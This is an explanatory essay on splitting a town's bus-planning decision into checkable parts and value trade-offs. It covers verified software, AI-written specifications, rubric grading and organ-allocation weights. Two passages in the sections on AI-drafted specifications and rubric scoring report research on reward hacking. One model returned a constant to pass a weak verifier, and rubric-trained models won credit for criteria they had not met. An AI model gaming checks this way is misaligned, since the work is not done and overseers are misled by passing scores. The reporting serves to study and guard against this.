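The calculation is a weighted sum. Suppose experts rate two bullets from 0 to 100, where higher is always better. In this invented example, bullet Q scores 60 for stopping, 70 for limiting injury and 65 for bystander safety, while bullet R scores 90, 20 and 70. With equal weights, Q gets 65 and R gets 60, so Q wins. If stopping counts for 60 per cent and the others for 20 per cent each, the same expert ratings give Q 63 and R 72, so R wins.

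Denver adopted a bullet that both sides accepted. The experts had rated it as stopping people more effectively than the old one without injuring them more severely. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992), in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, later argued more generally that people who don't use explicit methods to deal with uncertainty will fail to separate facts from values, waste knowledge and quarrel needlessly. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Hammond with resolving policy disputes and drawing attention to this separation.

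The method gave both sides a way they had lacked to compare many bullets by qualities they cared about. But Denver was also lucky that the market offered a bullet with more stopping power than the old one that didn't cause worse wounds. The two sides had been fighting as if no such bullet could exist. Everybody could prefer it to the old one, whatever weights they used. If every effective bullet had caused terrible wounds, the decision would have depended on the weights, and both sides would have been much less likely to accept the result. Accounts of the success also come mainly from the people who ran the study.

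The choice of three qualities had already narrowed the dispute. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a federal report from 1975, describes the national debate. Some opponents said that hollow-point bullets were not permitted in international warfare, and others replied that the traditional police bullet didn't comply with the Hague Convention either. Rating the injuries that bullets cause can't settle whether police may use bullets on citizens that soldiers may not use on enemies. The report also mentions medical examiners who saw no difference between the wounds that different bullets caused. Denver's experts could usefully address a factual disagreement like this one.

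### Getting opponents to state a fact

The Denver specialists could rate bullets on qualities everyone understood, but separating facts from values is harder when the experts themselves are on opposite sides. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, describe an attempt to get such experts to agree on what they disagreed about. The dispute was over new high-voltage power lines in New York and Minnesota, and involved farmers' land, nuclear power and distrust of the utility companies as well as health. Mazur refereed between four experts who had argued that the fields around the lines were not hazardous, and Marino and Becker, who thought they might be.

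In their first list of facts, the two critics claimed that the fields can cause biological effects, that such effects are likely near the lines, and that nobody can show them to be harmless. Most of the other experts called this vague and untestable. Refuting the first claim, for example, would require ruling out every possible biological effect. In their revised version, the critics said that people exposed to a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour, and they gave examples of what to measure. A study could refute this. One of the four experts still found it almost impossible to judge, and asked for exact field levels and a complete list of measurements. Two others found it specific enough to disagree with, and the fourth didn't comment.

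The exchange also settled one point without any research. Marino and Becker believed that one opponent thought biological effects were impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not hold that view. The two sides had been fighting for about three years with almost no direct contact.

But after all this work, the four experts refused to debate the claims. One feared that a debate would give Marino's arguments credibility they didn't deserve, and another that an untried procedure might "go wrong". Mazur concluded that many technical disputes are really about political goals, and that the facts may matter less to the contestants than to members of the public who haven't yet taken a side. The account covers only one dispute, and two of its three authors were parties to it. Still, it draws an important distinction between whether a question can be tested and whether the people disputing it want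 to test it.

Mazur and colleagues also argue that facts and values don't need to be completely separated, which answers the objection that they never can be. Values can stay mixed with the facts if all the parties share them or if they are too subtle to affect the decision. In the bus town, for example, people can count accidents without first setting aside their shared belief that accidents are bad.

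### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science have a more difficult objection, now called the argument from inductive risk. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists make a value judgment in the very act of accepting a hypothesis. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner found the earlier arguments against value-free science too frail. Critics had pointed out that scientists choose what to study and have preferences, but defenders could reply that the choice comes before the science starts and that a good scientist keeps the preferences out.

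This affects a number in the bus task that looks straightforward. Suppose the assistant has to tell the council whether the 60-minute round trip will hold once the college term starts, and estimates the probability at 85 per cent. If the council relies on 60 minutes and the traffic is worse, buses will run late all autumn. If it plans for a longer trip, each route will need a fifth bus, and the town must drop one of its three routes to stay within budget, perhaps unnecessarily.

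How sure the council should be before relying on the claim depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *A* the harm of relying on it if it is false, and *R* the harm of refusing to rely on it if it is true. Relying on the claim does less expected harm when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which means *p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*). If late buses would be three times as bad as needlessly losing a route, the threshold is 75 per cent, and the council should plan for three routes. If they would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent, and it should plan for two, even though the evidence about the traffic is the same. If the assistant simply reports that the round trip takes 60 minutes, it has chosen a threshold for the council without telling them.

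Conventions can hide the choice equally well. Researchers often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than five per cent of the time. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. Mazur and colleagues point out that a study of radiation and cancer with a result at the six per cent level could officially find no effect, even though it clearly suggested one.

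The main reply, which Richard Jeffrey developed in 1956, is that scientists don't have to accept any hypothesis. They can report its probability and let other people decide whether it is high enough. This helps when people use the same hypothesis for different purposes. An 85 per cent chance that a bus will be on time may satisfy someone going shopping but worry a patient who has waited six months for a hospital appointment, and no single verdict could suit them both.

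Rudner had already considered this reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 85 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 85 per cent, and so has still made a value judgment. This seems hasty, because a wrong probability usually does less harm than a wrong yes or no. If the right figure was 84 per cent, hardly anyone will suffer from the mistake, and the assistant can reduce the risk further by giving a range. The harm can be just as large, though, when the figure lies close to the threshold at which somebody would act.

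Heather Douglas makes a stronger version of the argument. By about 1980, she writes, "value-free" science had come to mean science that excluded moral, political and other non-epistemic values but allowed values that guide the choice between theories. Most people also accepted that moral values may affect which projects scientists choose and what they may do to human subjects. Douglas argues that scientists also need non-epistemic values within the research itself. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses experiments in which rats were given dioxin. Different pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers, because some slides were hard to classify. A pathologist has to risk either a false alarm by counting the doubtful cases as cancer or a missed danger by leaving them out. Any probability calculated from the counts depends on these decisions.

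The assistant's 85 per cent would depend on similar choices. Somebody would have decided whether to include the week when a water main burst, and whether to discard a run that took 75 minutes because the driver had helped a passenger with a wheelchair. An analyst who drops that run as an exception has more or less assumed that the network isn't for such passengers. The council can't review hundreds of these decisions and wouldn't want to.

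The reply therefore succeeds for the last step, where there is one clear uncertainty and someone entitled to set the threshold. The judgments made along the way remain, but the assistant can show which of them matter by repeating the calculation without the doubtful runs. A change from 85 to 86 per cent wouldn't affect the decision at either threshold, but a change from 85 to 92 would cross the 90 per cent threshold, and the council would need to know about the passenger with the wheelchair.

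### A test for a tame component

Before handing a piece of the bus task to an assistant as tame, the town can ask four things about it:

1. Do people who disagree about the purpose of the buses accept the same question and the same check, before they have seen the answer?
2. Could the check show that an answer is wrong?
3. Has somebody written down what the check assumes about the other components, and made someone responsible for checking it?
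4. Have the people who will bear the cost of a mistake had a say in how sure the check must be, or would the answer be the same at any threshold they might defend?

Choosing the routes fails at the first question, because one camp will judge a network by how many passengers it carries and the other by who can reach a stop. Smaller questions about the routes can pass, such as whether a full-sized bus can turn at the end of a particular street. A driver can try the turn on a quiet morning, as long as somebody also checks it in the evening, when residents have parked their cars.

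The timetable does better, since both camps accept the budget arithmetic and it can show that a proposal doesn't fit. But the round-trip time has to satisfy the fourth question separately, because of inductive risk. Whether the timetable fits the budget is a tame question if a round trip is assumed to take 60 minutes, but without that assumption the council first has to say how sure it wants to be about the figure.

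Driver shifts, which look like the tamest component, show why the third question is needed. Three routes with four buses each, running 13 hours a day, need 156 hours of driving. Suppose a shift lasts at most eight hours, including a half-hour break, and drivers can change over only at the end of a 60-minute round trip. Each driver can then make at most seven round trips, so the town needs at least 23 drivers a day. If the bus company also charges their breaks to the council's budget, that adds 69 hours over a six-day week. The timetable that passed its own check at 936 hours then uses 1,005 and exceeds the limit. The person who checked it did the arithmetic correctly but assumed that somebody else was paying for the breaks.

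Shift scheduling can also fail at the first question. A program may save money by giving drivers split shifts, which cover the morning and evening rush hours with an unpaid gap between them. If the drivers and the company have already agreed on rules for split shifts, the program can apply them and an inspector can check the result. If they haven't, choosing the cheapest schedule determines who will be at work when their children come home from school. Boston had a similar problem in 2017, when parents rejected school start times that an algorithm had worked out to suit the buses.

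## Specifying and checking the tame components

The people who checked the bus town's timetable and the people who planned its drivers' shifts made different assumptions about who paid for breaks. If both had written their assumptions down, somebody could have noticed the disagreement before the first bus ran. Software engineers do this with contracts. A contract is a promise that a result will have certain properties as long as certain assumptions hold.

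### How contracts combine

A contract has the form "if A, then G", where A is a list of interface assumptions and G is a list of guaranteed properties. For the shift planner, A might be that a round trip takes at most 60 minutes and that the bus company pays for breaks. G might be that every driver gets a half-hour break, that no shift exceeds eight hours, and that the shifts add nothing to the council's bill. If roadworks stretch the trip to 80 minutes, drivers may miss their breaks, but because A is false, the planner still satisfies the contract.

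Two contracts fit together if each component's assumptions follow from the other's guarantees and from separately checked facts, such as running times. Even then, the combined system can fail while both components meet their contracts.

This can happen when the assumptions run in a circle. Suppose the station has a single bay. The main-road planner promises that if the estate bus arrives on time, the main-road bus will pick up its passengers and leave on time. The estate planner promises that if the main-road bus leaves on time, the next estate bus will find the bay free and arrive on time. Each planner assumes what the other guarantees. If every bus is late one morning, both assumptions are false, so neither planner has broken a promise, but the passengers still miss their trains. The promises prevent this only if one bus is sure to leave or arrive on time whatever the others do. If that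 is the first bus of the day, and every later promise depends only on an earlier bus, the guarantees hold in turn.

The town may also not get what it wants even if every guarantee is met. Two planners who each promise to use no more than 600 hours can keep their promises and use 1,200 in total. A gap in the service is harder to notice than an overrun in the budget. If the estate bus reaches the station at 8.41 and the last main-road bus that gets to the hospital by nine leaves at 8.40, passengers changing buses will be late even though both buses run as promised. Somebody therefore has to write a contract for the whole journey and show that it follows from the contracts for the parts.

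### The timetable, worked through

In the plan before the council, three routes with four buses each together use 936 service hours a week, and 14 late-evening round trips bring the total to 950. The contract assumes that a round trip takes 60 minutes and that the company pays for breaks. It guarantees three conditions, which a program can check without information about the purpose of the buses.

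| Condition | How the program checks it | Longest round trip at which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The plan uses at most 1,000 hours | Add up the hours of all the trips | 63 minutes |
| No bus is in two places at once | Compare the end of each trip with the start of the same bus's next one | 60 minutes |
| Every driver gets a break | Add half an hour to the seven trips in a full shift and compare the total with eight hours | 64 minutes |

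The plan passes. Now suppose journeys take 10 per cent longer than in the world model, so that a round trip takes 66 minutes. If the town keeps all its trips, it needs 950 × 1.1 = 1,045 hours, which is 45 too many. Keeping a bus every 15 minutes as well would take even more hours, because each route would need a fifth bus. A bus that should leave at nine is still six minutes away, and a driver with seven trips and a break needs a shift of eight hours and twelve minutes. All three conditions fail because they all depend on the round-trip time. The proof is still valid, because it only covered round trips of 60 minutes.

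The last column of the table is therefore more useful to the council than the word "passed", because it shows that the budget has some slack and the vehicle schedule has none. If the town allows 63 minutes for each trip, buses run 45 seconds further apart, but the plan uses 997.5 hours and meets all three conditions. The revised plan can absorb a delay of 5 per cent but not 10 per cent.

### Faults at the edges of the proofs

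In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so that the service survives if one of them crashes. The researchers read the code, tested it for more than eight months, and found 16 faults despite the proofs.

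Eleven of these faults were in the "shim layer", the thin unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers also looked for faults in the protocols, the complicated procedures that keep the computers in agreement, but found none.

Most of the shim faults came from a false assumption about a neighbouring component. In a system called Verdi, the programmers assumed that the operating system would deliver a client's request in one piece. Sometimes it delivered only part, and the server crashed. The algorithms in Chapar required a reliable network, but the programmers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. These mistakes resemble the bus town's assumption about the 60-minute trip.

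One of the specification faults shows how an omission from one contract can matter when it is combined with another. IronFleet's server carried out each request only once, even if the network delivered it twice, but its developers hadn't put this in the specification. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. They then combined the server's specification with that of a simple counter running on it, and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't think the consistency property they had promised included this protection, so two groups of specialists had read the same technical term differently.

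The most alarming fault was in the tools. If IronFleet's theorem prover crashed, the program that managed the checks misinterpreted the output and reported success, even for code that asserted something false. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues caution against comparing the prototypes' fault counts with those of mature products. Still, they sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol faults, with at least one in each system. They give a good reason for the difference. A single mistake in unproved code can cause a failure, but a proved component can fail only if a mistake in the code is matched by one in the specification or the verifier.

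Later studies found a similar pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the known faults in CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, with a proof that the translation is correct. None was in the proved parts, and most were in the last stage, which prints the instructions. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found errors in specifications for code from Amazon's cloud business. To save effort, the original verifiers had checked one function using a simplified stand-in for another function it called, and a fault in the stand-in hid an error in the specification. Some faults had survived for years, even though the developers had measured how much of the code their checks covered.

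These results support proving the parts that can be proved, and suggest that most testing should focus on where those parts meet everything else. Fonseca and colleagues built tests along these lines that detected 13 of the 16 faults in their study. They also recommend breaking a program on purpose to see whether the verifier rejects it. In the bus town, somebody could delete one driver's break from the timetable and rerun the check, and should also ride the whole route and time it on a wet Monday in term time.

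### Specifications drafted by AI

Writing contracts is slow work, and people now ask language models for a first draft. A draft can be too weak, so that wrong results pass, or too strong, so that right ones fail. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, give the example of a program that must find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any place where the number occurs is too weak. One that requires every number in the list to be larger than the last is too strong, because it rules out lists with repeats. (They call a specification sound if it isn't too weak and complete if it isn't too strong. Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.)

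Researchers gave six models 581 tasks from a programming competition site and asked for formal specifications instead of programs. They graded each specification by turning it into a program that accepts or rejects examples. Many of the examples came from competitors who had tried to break one another's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that was right on every example for 77.8 per cent of the tasks. Two other leading models scored 51 and 58 per cent, and three open models scored between 21 and 26. Several stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what current systems can do.

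Two of the details will probably matter for longer than the scores. The researchers could also test GPT-5.3-Codex's ordinary programming on 187 of the problems for which it wrote faulty specifications, and it solved 153 of them in Python. It could often solve a problem without correctly specifying what counted as a solution. Its specifications also scored 77 per cent on examples that they should accept, but only 58 per cent once the researchers added examples that they should reject. A town that tests its specification only on good timetables will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

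Asking another model to compare the draft with the request takes less work than collecting examples, but is less reliable. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own faulty specifications, it passed 49 out of 191. One reason may be that a reader who has just seen the request expects to find it in the specification. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *claimcheck* by using two models. One translates the formal specification back into plain English without seeing the request, and the other compares the translation with the request. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass. The translation will mention only the ordering requirement, and the second model can notice that the output isn't required to contain the same items as the input.

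They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. They scored each method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. Their method scored between 88 and 93 per cent, compared with 80 to 84 per cent for a single model given both texts. A third of the pairs were harmless rewordings, so a model couldn't score well just by detecting edits. Part of the gain came from giving the second model a list of harmless rewordings and common errors. In a version where the judge was also given the formal text, the advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge. All 182 faulty specifications in one of the four languages had already passed formal verification.

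Experts can miss the same kind of fault. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. He prefers to let users judge examples. In one system, the model searches for inputs on which its candidate programs give different answers, and the user chooses the right answer. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used short problems, but the method requires little of users, who never have to read a formula.

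An AI system can satisfy a weak specification without doing the task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned rewards when its programs passed a verifier. For a problem about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the answer not be negative. The model wrote a program that always returned the same number, and the verifier correctly passed it. Similarly, if the specification for a bus timetable limits the hours and protects the breaks but sets no minimum service, a program could meet it by scheduling no buses.

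All these methods depend on somebody who knows what the request meant. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that no program can fully check a formula against a person's intention, because only that person knows it. The bus town has two camps with different intentions, so examples can also show where the camps disagree. Suppose the assistant shows both camps a timetable with one bus a day from the largest estate and asks whether the estate has a service. If one camp answers yes and the other no, they still interpret "service" differently because they disagree about what the buses are for, and the component isn't yet tame.

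### Scoring open-ended work against a rubric

Some components can't be checked with a formula. For example, the town will need a leaflet that explains the two possible networks to residents, and no program can prove that a leaflet is clear. AI developers use a rubric for work like this, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A grader, usually a language model, decides whether the work meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

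The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote the criteria. In all, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to build it (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). A rubric can also serve as a training signal. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. They then trained a small model to produce answers that scored well on those criteria. On HealthBench, it did up to 31 per cent better, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's rating from 1 to 10. It had a smaller advantage over a model whose judge could compare each answer with a reference.

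The same judge model graded the answers in training and in the final test, so some of the gain may reflect that model's grading tendencies. The evidence that rubrics match human preferences comes from a test in which Gunjal and colleagues altered answers that practitioners had approved and counted how often judges rated the originals higher. Judges with a rubric did so more often than judges without one, and the rubric helped small judges most. But spotting a deliberately altered answer is easier than choosing between two honest attempts.

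#### How far physicians agree

HealthBench also includes physicians' verdicts on whether answers met the criteria, so researchers can see how often experts agree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases, though most cases had only two physicians. An AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. In Japan, two physicians graded the same 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026) and agreed on 75.6 per cent, which is about halfway between the agreement expected by chance and perfect agreement.

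These figures favor AI graders, since a grader that agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other is doing about as well as anyone can expect. They also make rubrics look worse, because an item on which a quarter of expert pairs disagree is a much less exact check than adding up bus hours. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained very little of the variation in verdicts. Most of it was specific to particular cases, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much.

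The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high in conversations that lacked context or had ambiguous wording as in conversations without uncertainty. They were no higher where the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling in missing information could reduce disagreement, although missing information accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation. For the leaflet, this means telling the graders who will read it and what those readers already know.

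#### Better scores and worse answers

Training against a rubric can raise the score while the answers get worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models on medical and science questions and compared the training grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models. With a weak grader, the model learned to get credit for criteria it hadn't met. Early in the medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39 per cent of the newly credited criteria, and by the end they rejected 65 per cent. Often a criterion had two requirements and the grader gave credit for meeting just one. A better grader kept the rejections between 15 and 21 per cent.

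But a better grader didn't solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. When the three strong models compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead.

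The judges in this experiment were also language models, though they agreed with human graders about as much as humans agreed with each other. The researchers trained each version only once and couldn't show that the imbalance in the rubric caused the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a later experiment that supports their explanation. Training on medical consultations raised the coverage of the answers by 5 points and lowered their appropriateness by 28, and the same thing happened in every repetition. Judges without a rubric again preferred the untrained model.

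This is easy to reproduce with a weighted sum. Suppose the town grades its leaflet with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used. Explaining both networks is essential (1.0), giving walking distances is important (0.7), and including a map is optional (0.3). Recommending one of the networks is a pitfall, and avoiding it counts 0.9. A leaflet that explains both networks, gives the distances, includes a map and urges residents to vote for the main road scores 2.0 out of 2.9, or 69 per cent. A neutral leaflet that explains both networks but omits the distances and the map scores 1.9, or 66 per cent. The biased leaflet scores higher even though avoiding bias has the second-largest weight.

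### Choosing a check for each component

A program that checks every trip can verify the bus hours, the vehicle schedule and the drivers' breaks. If an AI system searches through thousands of timetables, the specification also needs a minimum service, because a search that large is likely to find any loophole in the conditions. Somebody has to time the 60-minute round trip rather than prove it, and should time it again when the college term starts or the roadworks move. The best way to check the connection at the station is to have a person set out from the estate and try to reach the hospital by nine.

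The leaflet needs more than one check. A program can compare every time and distance in it with the timetable. Readers from both camps should judge whether it is neutral, and it should have to pass that test before anyone adds up points, so that points for including a map can't make up for bias. A rubric can then help assess the rest, such as whether the leaflet explains how to comment. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes similar combinations in AI training, with exact checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and cites work in which the combination did better than either alone. The town should also give the leaflet to a few residents who haven't seen the criteria, since they may notice faults the criteria don't cover.

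The same method could score the two networks, with points for frequent buses and for short walks, but the winner would depend on the weights, as it did with the two police bullets.

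## Setting out value trade-offs for people to decide

Suppose the assistant has found four bus networks that fit into 1,000 service hours and pass every other check. For each network it estimates how many times a week somebody will board a bus, and counts the share of residents who would live near a stop. These are invented figures:

| Plan | Weekly boardings | Residents near a stop |
|---|---|---|
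| A | 50,000 | 60% |
| B | 44,000 | 75% |
| C | 36,000 | 90% |
| D | 40,000 | 70% |

The town can drop D. B carries more passengers and reaches more residents, so both camps should prefer it to D. The other three plans are Pareto-efficient: for each of them, no other plan does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. If the town moves from one of these three to another, it gains passengers and loses coverage, or the reverse.

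The town can choose among the plans in two ways. People can first set a weight for each criterion and let the assistant find the plan with the best score. Or the assistant can first find the efficient plans, and people can then choose one knowing what they would give up.

Both procedures depend on the list of criteria. If D were the only plan with a late bus, it would become efficient as soon as somebody added evening service to the table. Both procedures also eliminate fewer plans when the list is long. If we compare two random plans on two unrelated criteria, one beats the other on both about half the time. With six, one beats the other on all of them about once in 32 comparisons. A council that accepts every criterion anyone suggests will therefore have nearly as many plans to choose from as it started with.

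### Fixing the weights first

The assistant can't add boardings to percentages, so it rescales each criterion from 0 for the worst plan to 1 for the best. A scores 1 for boardings and 0 for coverage, C scores 0 and 1, and B scores 0.57 and 0.5. If *w* is the weight on boardings and 1 − *w* the weight on coverage, the totals are:

- A: *w*
- B: 0.57*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*)
- C: 1 − *w*

Network C scores highest if *w* is below about 0.47, B if it is between about 0.47 and 0.54, and A if it is higher. With equal weights, B scores 0.54 and the other two score 0.50 each, but a small change in *w* in either direction would change which network the town gets.

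In this procedure, people give a single number. If a councillor has to state her weight before anyone has drawn the plans, she can't choose it to bring a bus to her own street. The town can also reuse the weight next year. Denver's officials did much the same with hypothetical bullets.

But the weight is harder to choose than it looks, because its meaning depends on the ranges in the table. A weight of one half means that going from 36,000 boardings to 50,000 is worth exactly as much as going from 60 per cent coverage to 90, not that passengers and coverage are equally important in general.

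If the ranges change, the same weight expresses a different priority. Suppose somebody adds plan E, with 22,000 boardings and 90 per cent coverage. Nobody would choose E, since C reaches just as many residents and carries more passengers. But E doubles the range of boardings, and with equal weights the totals become 0.50 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.75 for C. Adding E has therefore changed the winner from B to C. To express the same priorities as before, people would have to raise the weight on boardings from one half to two thirds, and then B would win again.

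When attribute ranges change, people tend to adjust their weights by less than the theory requires. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found this in experiments with both of the methods it tested.

### Splitting a criterion in two

The number of criteria can change the winner as well. Suppose the assistant replaces "residents near a stop" with two criteria, the share of residents near a stop and the share of homes near a stop, and every plan scores the same on both. The table contains no new information. But if the council still counts all its criteria equally, each now gets a third, so the weight on boardings falls from 1/2 to 1/3. C scores 0.67, B 0.52 and A 0.33. The town gets C instead of B, although nobody's values have changed. (Denver's equal weights also depended on there being three bullet qualities.)

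A careful council would notice that the two new criteria overlap and would give each less weight, but experiments suggest that it would still give them too much in total. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes of three objectives. The number of attributes ranged from three to six in total, so some objectives were described in more detail than others. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail.

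Weber and colleagues found this bias with several weighting techniques. It was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from people's judgments of whole options, as in Denver, than when people weighted the attributes one by one. The researchers suggest that spelling out an attribute makes people notice it more and think of it more readily.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers another explanation for the bias and a way to correct it. It proposes that people start by giving equal weight to everything in a group, then adjust towards what they really think, but stop too soon. Suppose the councillors would give boardings a weight of 1/2 if they thought hard enough, but they start from 1/3 and get only halfway there. They end up at 0.42, and C still wins.

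People can guard against this by deciding how much coverage counts as a whole before dividing it up. Listing more aspects of coverage then no longer adds to its total weight, but whoever groups the criteria still decides where people start. An assistant that draws up the list can therefore influence the result without recommending anything. It might easily think of five aspects of coverage and only one of passenger numbers.

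### Choosing from the efficient plans

The second procedure needs no weights. The assistant can search for the plan with the most boardings among those that reach at least 60 per cent of residents, then repeat the search for 65 per cent, 70 per cent and so on. It discards any plan that is worse than another on one measure and no better on the other, and shows people the rest.

People can then consider the trade-offs in units they understand. Moving from A to B loses 6,000 boardings a week and brings another 15 per cent of residents near a stop. Moving from B to C loses 8,000 more boardings a week and brings a further 15 per cent near a stop. If the town has 40,000 residents, 15 per cent is 6,000 people, so the first move gives up one weekly boarding for each resident it brings near a stop, and the second gives up one and a third. Someone who thinks the first move gives up too much should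 choose A, someone who accepts the first but not the second should choose B, and someone who accepts both should choose C.

These prices correspond exactly to the weights of 0.54 and 0.47 at which the winner changed, but they are much easier to argue about. They also stay the same if somebody adds plan E or splits coverage into two identical criteria, because neither change affects which of the other plans are efficient. The splitting effect could still return when people read the results, since a table with two coverage columns might make coverage look more important.

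The list can also include plans that no weights would ever select. If B reached only 72 per cent of residents, it would still be efficient, since A would reach fewer people and C would carry fewer. But either A or C would beat it on the weighted total, whatever *w* was. A town that wanted to avoid both extremes might prefer B all the same, and it could find B only by looking at the list. (Theorists of clumsy solutions also look for compromises without using weights.)

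Choosing from a list is harder for people, however, because they have to study the plans, make the choice themselves and answer for it. Residents will look for their own street on each map, and those with the most time for meetings may get their way. A simple graph can show two criteria but not six, and few people will read through 300 efficient plans. The predictions also need to be accurate. If the predicted boardings could be wrong by 5,000 either way, the difference of 6,000 between A and B may not be real.

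Some choices also come up too often for people to make each one separately. When a lung donor dies, doctors have to find a recipient quickly, so they need a rule with the weights already set.

### A score for donated lungs

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for allocating donated organs. Since March 2023 it has ranked lung patients by a composite score. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, set out the plan for OPTN's board. The previous system sorted patients into 36 classes by distance, blood type and age, and compared their medical need only within each class. A patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could therefore rank behind a much less urgent patient at 249 miles. The new score adds everything up, to a maximum of 100 points. OPTN changed the weights in 2026:

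| Component | Points in 2023 | Points since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Long expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
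| Hospital close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

A patient gets a rating on each component, and the weight determines how many points the rating is worth. The ratings involve value judgments too. If a patient can expect to live *d* more days over the next year without a transplant, the 2023 score gives her

25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) / 24

points for urgency. With no days left she gets all 25, but with half a year she gets only about four. A straight line would have given her 12.5. The committee that designed the score chose the curve because losing one day takes away a quarter of the time of a patient who has four days, but only a hundredth of the time of a patient who has a hundred. For survival after a transplant, it decided that every extra day should count the same.

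#### Where the weights came from

The committee first worked out what weights the old rules implied. For lungs from adult donors, distance accounted for about 81 per cent of the weight, medical priority for 10, blood type for 5 and the patient's age for 4. Miller and Alcorn note that nobody had looked at the old system in this way before, so the country had been giving distance eight times as much weight as medical priority without stating it.

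The committee then asked people to weigh the criteria using the analytic hierarchy process, in which participants compare criteria two at a time and a calculation turns their answers into weights. In a first trial, the group designing the score gave medical urgency the most weight, at 25.77 per cent, followed by childhood at 24.8 per cent, according to OPTN's *Meeting Summary* (2020). In the summer of 2020, OPTN opened the exercise to everyone and received 196 responses. OPTN (2020) reported that 44 per cent of the participants were professionals at transplant hospitals, 31 per cent were patients, and 9 per cent worked for organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals.

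Participants gave high priority to children, to survival before and after a transplant, and to patients who are biologically hard to match. Most ranked efficiency low. People from procurement organisations, who would have to run the system, ranked it higher, but there were only about 18 of them, too few to change the average much.

The weights in Miller and Alcorn's briefing can't all belong to the same set. They report that people wanted about 25 per cent of the score for each kind of survival, 20 for children, around 12 for living donors and 10 for efficiency. That leaves about 8 per cent for patients who are hard to match, but they also report that participants gave this group about 40. The 196 participants were volunteers, so we can't treat them as representative of the public.

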